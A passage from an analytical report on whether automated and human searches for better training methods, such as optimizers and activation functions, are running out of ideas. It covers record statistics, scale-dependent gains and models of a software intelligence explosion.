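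We therefore can't infer the size of records from their frequency. Even if no gain could exceed 2%, records would keep arriving at the same rate while adding almost nothing. We can use the rule to check whether a search resembles independent draws, since 700 independent draws should contain about seven records. Karpathy's agent kept 20 changes from about 700 experiments. Some of the 20 may have been noise, but we would expect more than seven from a search that builds on its earlier successes.

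How much the best value grows depends on the tail of the distribution. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, the chance of a gain falls very quickly as the gain gets larger. In a heavy-tailed one, such as the Pareto distribution, gains many times the usual size still turn up now and then. The table scales four distributions so that the best of 100 draws is typically a 1% speedup:

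| Distribution of gains | Best value grows roughly as | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (bell curve) | $\sqrt{\log K}$ | 1% | 1.6% | 2% |
| Exponential | $\log K$ | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Lognormal | $e^{\sqrt{\log K}}$ | 1% | 4% | 11% |
| Pareto, $\beta=2$ | $K^{1/2}$ | 1% | 10% | 100% |

In the Pareto case, the chance of a gain larger than $x$ falls as $x^{-\beta}$. In the lognormal row, the logarithm of the gain has a standard deviation of 1.

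All four searches have the same record after 100 draws, but after a million, one has found a 2% speedup and another has doubled the speed of training. The first 100 results are only weak evidence of which case applies. The best draw typically beats the second best by about 40% in the Pareto case and 15% in the exponential one, but the gap varies too much for one search to tell them apart. The forecast depends mainly on very large gains, which a short record is unlikely to include.

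The stock of ideas can also grow as people use it, because new ideas are often combinations of old ones. If a recipe can include or leave out each of 20 techniques, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible recipes, and one more technique doubles that number. Most combinations are useless, and Jones repeats a comparison to chicken ice cream attributed to the economist George Akerlof. But if gains follow an exponential distribution and researchers can sort through all the combinations, each new technique raises the best gain by about the same amount. Estimating the number of ideas left the way one counts fish in a lake ignores this growth.

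Jones favours a model with thin tails and a growing number of combinations. In the older model he compares it with, gains follow a Pareto distribution and the number of important new ideas each year stays constant. But by one measure, the number of breakthrough patents granted each year in the United States rose more than twentyfold during the twentieth century. Jones acknowledges that all such measures are imperfect. The evidence also covers the whole economy, so it may not apply to optimizers or neural networks.

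### How much a failed search should change the odds

Suppose someone thinks that a large improvement to current optimizers may exist, and a search then fails to find one. If no such improvement exists, failure was certain. If one does exist, the search had a chance $p$ of finding it, so failure had probability $1-p$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds after the failure}=\text{odds before}\times(1-p)$$

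Here $p$ is the product of the three chances from the start of this section. The table starts from even odds, or a 50% chance that the improvement exists:

| Searcher | In the space | Proposed | Recognized | $p$ | Chance that it exists, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 10% | 50% | 2.5% | 49% |
| Strong | 98% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 9% |

If 100 searches like the weak one all failed, and they were fully independent, the chance would fall to about 7%. But if they all used the same search space, they would all miss any improvement outside it, so the chance would fall only to about 33%. More searches in the same space would not lower it much further.

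Researchers can learn something about $p$ by checking whether a searcher finds an idea they already know exists. Epoch AI's test of whether agents could match SDPO did this, but only for one invention. The two million random programs were a similar test because the search space included AdamW, and none of them matched it. A searcher that cannot find AdamW would probably miss anything better, so its failure to find a better optimizer should barely change the odds that one exists. Those odds should fall sharply if a searcher regularly rediscovered hidden inventions of the same kind and then found nothing new.

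## Whether the record points to few ideas left or to weak searches

When a search finds no better method, there may be little left to find, or the search may have been poor. The past ten years of results are consistent with both explanations and with two more. Good ideas may show a benefit only at a scale that takes too much compute to search, or the small gains already found may add up to more than they seem to. All four explanations could be partly true, but each leads to a different forecast.

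### Little left near current methods

Innovations that greatly improve a model without extra training compute are probably hard to find, because if one lay close to current methods, researchers would probably have found it already. This argument comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that gives its author's personal views.

If a region of the search space has few improvements left, different searches there should find different formulas that work about equally well. The tuned comparisons fit this prediction. Optimizers that treat each weight separately averaged less than a 1.2x speedup over AdamW, and several activation functions gave nearly the same loss when used inside a gate.

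*Muon is Not That Special* (2026) reports similar ties between Muon, which sets all the singular values of an update to about 1, and its variants. The paper introduces Freon, a family of optimizers that ranges from ordinary gradient descent through Muon to updates that take the largest steps in the gradient's weakest directions. Random or inverted singular values worked as well as Muon's. A search that varied only these values would therefore find many ties and few improvements.

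But all this evidence comes from small parts of the space of possible designs. Muon lay just outside the space that the Lion search covered. METR rates Muon a breakthrough, defined as a new research contribution that others adopt widely, and lists Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 among the models that used it.

Rohan Anil, who helped develop a large-scale version of the optimizer Shampoo, partly agrees with this explanation. In June 2026 he remarked that researchers search close to existing methods and that a much better optimizer exists. This is an expert's judgement, and it will count as evidence only when other people can test such an optimizer against tuned AdamW and Muon.

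There is also some evidence against diminishing returns in AI research as a whole. In its November report on Anthropic, summarized in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3x to 3x, and saw no strong diminishing returns. But capabilities also depend on data, compute and post-training, so they could keep improving even if nobody found a better optimizer.

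### Searches too weak to tell

If weak searchers explain the poor yield, a stronger searcher should get further on the same task.

On the optimizer speedrun, Claude Fable 5 closed about twice as much of the gap to the human record as Claude Opus 4.8 did. The choice of agent program mattered less. According to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Kimi K3 closed 52% of the gap with one program and 46% with another.

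So the weaker models stalled before reaching the limit of the task. But people had already gone further than any of the agents on the optimizer speedrun, so better recipes were already known to exist. The result is evidence of how well the agents search, but it doesn't show whether the human record can be beaten.

Owen and Bye's test is more direct, because they knew SDPO worked and the agents still missed most of its gain. If the same agents failed to find other methods, that would be weak evidence that there are none.

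The published record probably overstates how often automated searches succeed, because unsuccessful searches are less likely to become papers. METR warns that reports of AI's contributions to optimization problems are biased towards successes, which makes them hard to generalize from.

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from public information that AI can now take over the engineering side of AI development. He thinks that if scaling trends continue, models may become creative enough to replace human researchers in proposing new directions. In that case, the failures of earlier automated searches would be a poor guide to what later ones will find.

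The trouble with blaming the searcher is that it can excuse any failure, unless researchers run more tests like the one with SDPO.

### Ideas that show their worth only at scale

A proxy task can also mislead a strong searcher. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as $aC^{-\alpha}$ with the old method and $bC^{-\beta}$ with the new one, where $C$ is training compute. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute multiplier of the new method:

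$$M(C)=\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha}C^{\,\beta/\alpha-1}$$

If $\alpha=\beta$, the multiplier $M$ is the same at every scale, and if $\beta$ is larger, $M$ grows with compute. With $\alpha=0.10$ and $\beta=0.12$, for example, $M$ grows as $C^{0.2}$. A method that needs twice the old method's compute at $10^{16}$ operations would then reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 12.6 at $10^{23}$, but a search on small models would reject it.

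Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for such differences in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before them, at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9x at an easy loss target and 29x at a harder one that took more compute. By extrapolation, they then divided up the progress between 2012 and 2023, at a training budget of $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations:

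| Change | Multiplier | Share of the total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352x | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7x | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

The second row shows the switch from a 2020 rule, which put most extra compute into larger models, to the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, which increases model size and data equally. Its benefit also grows with scale. In small models, the same set of ideas gave a gain of less than 100x, even with generous estimates of the gains from better data and tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens).

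*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a survey of model families and some small experiments. It attributes perhaps 99% of historical gains to advances that depend on compute. One example is multi-query attention, which saves memory and did little for the small models of 2019 but became important in large ones. Epoch AI adds training from human feedback and training to reason, which probably would not have helped a model like GPT-2 much.

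The numbers are less certain than the idea. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with at most 29 million weights and extrapolated the LSTM results about five orders of magnitude beyond their experiments. Researchers have also tuned LSTMs far less at scale than Transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better hyperparameters could narrow the gap. Josephson relied on the literature to classify most advances and tested only a 165-million-weight model.

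The record of automated search provides little direct evidence for this explanation. The advantages of Muon and the Evolved Transformer shrank as models grew. SwiGLU's lead over squared ReLU grew, but only to about 1% of the loss. Gundlach and colleagues found that Adam's advantage over plain gradient descent changed little with scale, as did the combined benefit of the main changes made to the Transformer since 2017.

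However, nearly all the searches kept only candidates that won on a small task. If some ideas become more useful with scale and others less useful, this method selects those that become less useful and discards many that become more useful. We would see shrinking gains whether or not better ideas existed at larger scales, so we can't tell from the shrinkage whether few ideas are left or the searches were weak.

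Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that large experiments may not be essential, because researchers may be able to extrapolate from small ones. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer experiments near that size than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. Josephson replies that the experiments people call small are larger than they used to be. A small experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100s, which could be enough to reveal an effect that a university group would miss.

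### Small gains that add up

Most of the gains in this report are a few percent, but they may still matter because successive gains multiply. According to Josephson, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that every leading company regularly finds compute multipliers, often of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and very occasionally 10x. Four gains of 1.2x multiply to slightly more than 2x, and 13 multiply to more than 10x.

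The NanoGPT speedrun is the best example. According to The Decoder, the records now add up to a 33x speedup, at roughly 16 hours of human work per 1% gain. A 33x speedup equals about 350 successive 1% gains, so the whole effort would come to about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work by one person. METR considers the estimate very uncertain. Most of the time went into ideas that failed.

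Combining gains from separate papers is less reliable. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains they had measured one at a time, they got 21.7x, but all the changes together gave only 7.9x. On a log scale, the combination kept about two-thirds of the predicted gain. At that rate, reaching 10x would take 19 gains of 1.2x instead of 13. The loss could be larger for changes that solve the same problem, such as two ways of limiting the size of weights.

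The speedrun avoids this problem because each record builds on all the earlier ones. But it measures only one small model with one target loss, and some of its speedup came from faster software.

Small gains also account for too little of past progress. An earlier statistical estimate put total progress in language-model algorithms at 22,000x between 2012 and 2023, far more than the 7.9x that Gundlach and colleagues measured in small models. Even in those small models, a handful of changes accounted for most of the gain. Many small finds are valuable, but they are probably not enough by themselves to continue progress at the historical rate.

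Better data may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI notes that progress of 10x a year would imply a million-fold difference in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart. It says the two models look too similar for new algorithms alone to explain that, and attributes much of the difference to filtered and synthetic data. Hardly any of the searches in this report looked for better data, so we can learn almost nothing from their results about how much better data helps.

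### What this means for progress without more hardware

Whether AI could improve very quickly through software alone depends partly on which explanation is right. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, defines the returns to research effort, $r$, as the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total effort so far doubles. Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers. Each doubling then takes

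$$2^{\,1/r-1}$$

times as long as the one before. At $r=0.7$ each takes 35% longer, and progress fades. At $r=3$ each takes 37% less time, and progress accelerates until $r$ falls.

Eth and Davidson base their estimates on the history of human research. For image recognition, their central estimate of $r$ is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Allowing for new capabilities and for improvements after pretraining raises their overall guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware, partly because researchers may have been picking the easy ideas at each new scale of compute, and with fixed hardware there would be no new scale.

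An Epoch AI author thinks software efficiency improves by about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, instead of the 3x used in some earlier work, which would raise the estimate of $r$. But if much of the improvement came from training a few old ideas at larger scale, the usual method attributes gains from compute to researchers, and $r$ should be lower. The author concludes that a software explosion is less likely than it had seemed, though still possible.

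Gundlach and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how the yearly rate of algorithmic improvement can mislead. Developers find no new ideas and keep training the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer on ever more compute. Their algorithms still appear to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but the advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x, so by that measure the rate of improvement is zero.

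Davidson estimates how far a fixed supply of compute would hold progress back. The estimate uses a standard economic formula for the pace of progress $Y$, as a multiple of today's, with research labour $L$ and compute $K$:

$$Y=\left[\tfrac12K^\rho+\tfrac12L^\rho\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The parameter $\rho$ sets how well labour can replace compute. If $\rho$ is negative and compute stays at today's level ($K=1$), unlimited labour can raise the pace to at most $2^{-1/\rho}$ times today's pace, or about 6x for $\rho=-0.4$ and 32x for $\rho=-0.2$. Estimates from other parts of the economy give ceilings between about 2x and 100x. Davidson thinks AI research is less constrained, with $\rho$ between −0.2 and 0, because smarter researchers can design better experiments and more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs.

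According to an automatic summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, the effective returns to adding AI researchers fall by about a factor of three, to below 1, if compute accounts for about two-thirds of the input to research.

Davidson and the Epoch AI author differ less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute will grow by at least five orders of magnitude within a year without more hardware. The Epoch AI author gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

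### Observations that would separate the explanations

Each pair of explanations leads to different expectations about some experiment:

| Explanations | What to observe | Favours the first | Favours the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few ideas left, or weak searchers | A much stronger searcher starts from the best human recipe | It stalls there too | It goes well beyond |
| Few ideas left, or ideas hidden by scale | A random sample of ideas rejected on small models, retested with 1,000 times the compute | They still lose | Some now win |
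| Few ideas left, or small gains that add up | Hours of work for each further 1% gain | The hours rise steeply | They stay roughly level |
| Weak searchers, or ideas hidden by scale | A better searcher with small experiments, against the same searcher with large ones | The better searcher finds gains that last at scale | Only larger experiments do |
| Weak searchers, or small gains that add up | The sizes of the gains that stronger searchers find | Large new methods appear | More small changes appear |
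| Ideas hidden by scale, or small gains that add up | The multiplier of a whole modern recipe at several sizes, with parts removed | One or two parts account for a growing gain | Many parts each keep a steady gain |

Two of these experiments have partial answers. Gundlach's scaling runs suggest that scale explains past progress better than small gains do, at least for the move to Transformers. On the optimizer speedrun, stronger agents found larger total gains but no fundamentally new method, so their progress so far looks more like an accumulation of small changes. The speedrun rewards small changes, though, so a fairer test would use a task where a new method has more room to improve results.

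The third row needs only better records. The speedrun's history already lists the gains, but the hours spent on them are rough estimates from two contributors and a language model. If participants logged their time, including time spent on failed attempts, the logs would show whether a 1% gain takes more hours to find than it used to.

For the rows about scale, the most useful proposal in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is to assign compute budgets at random. The laboratories with the most compute also tend to have many researchers and good data, so it is hard to tell which of these produced the gains. Giving comparable teams, or copies of the same agent, randomly chosen budgets would isolate the effect of compute. Their discoveries would then need to be tested at the same larger scale, since a team with a small budget could otherwise look successful by finding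 gains that disappear at that scale.
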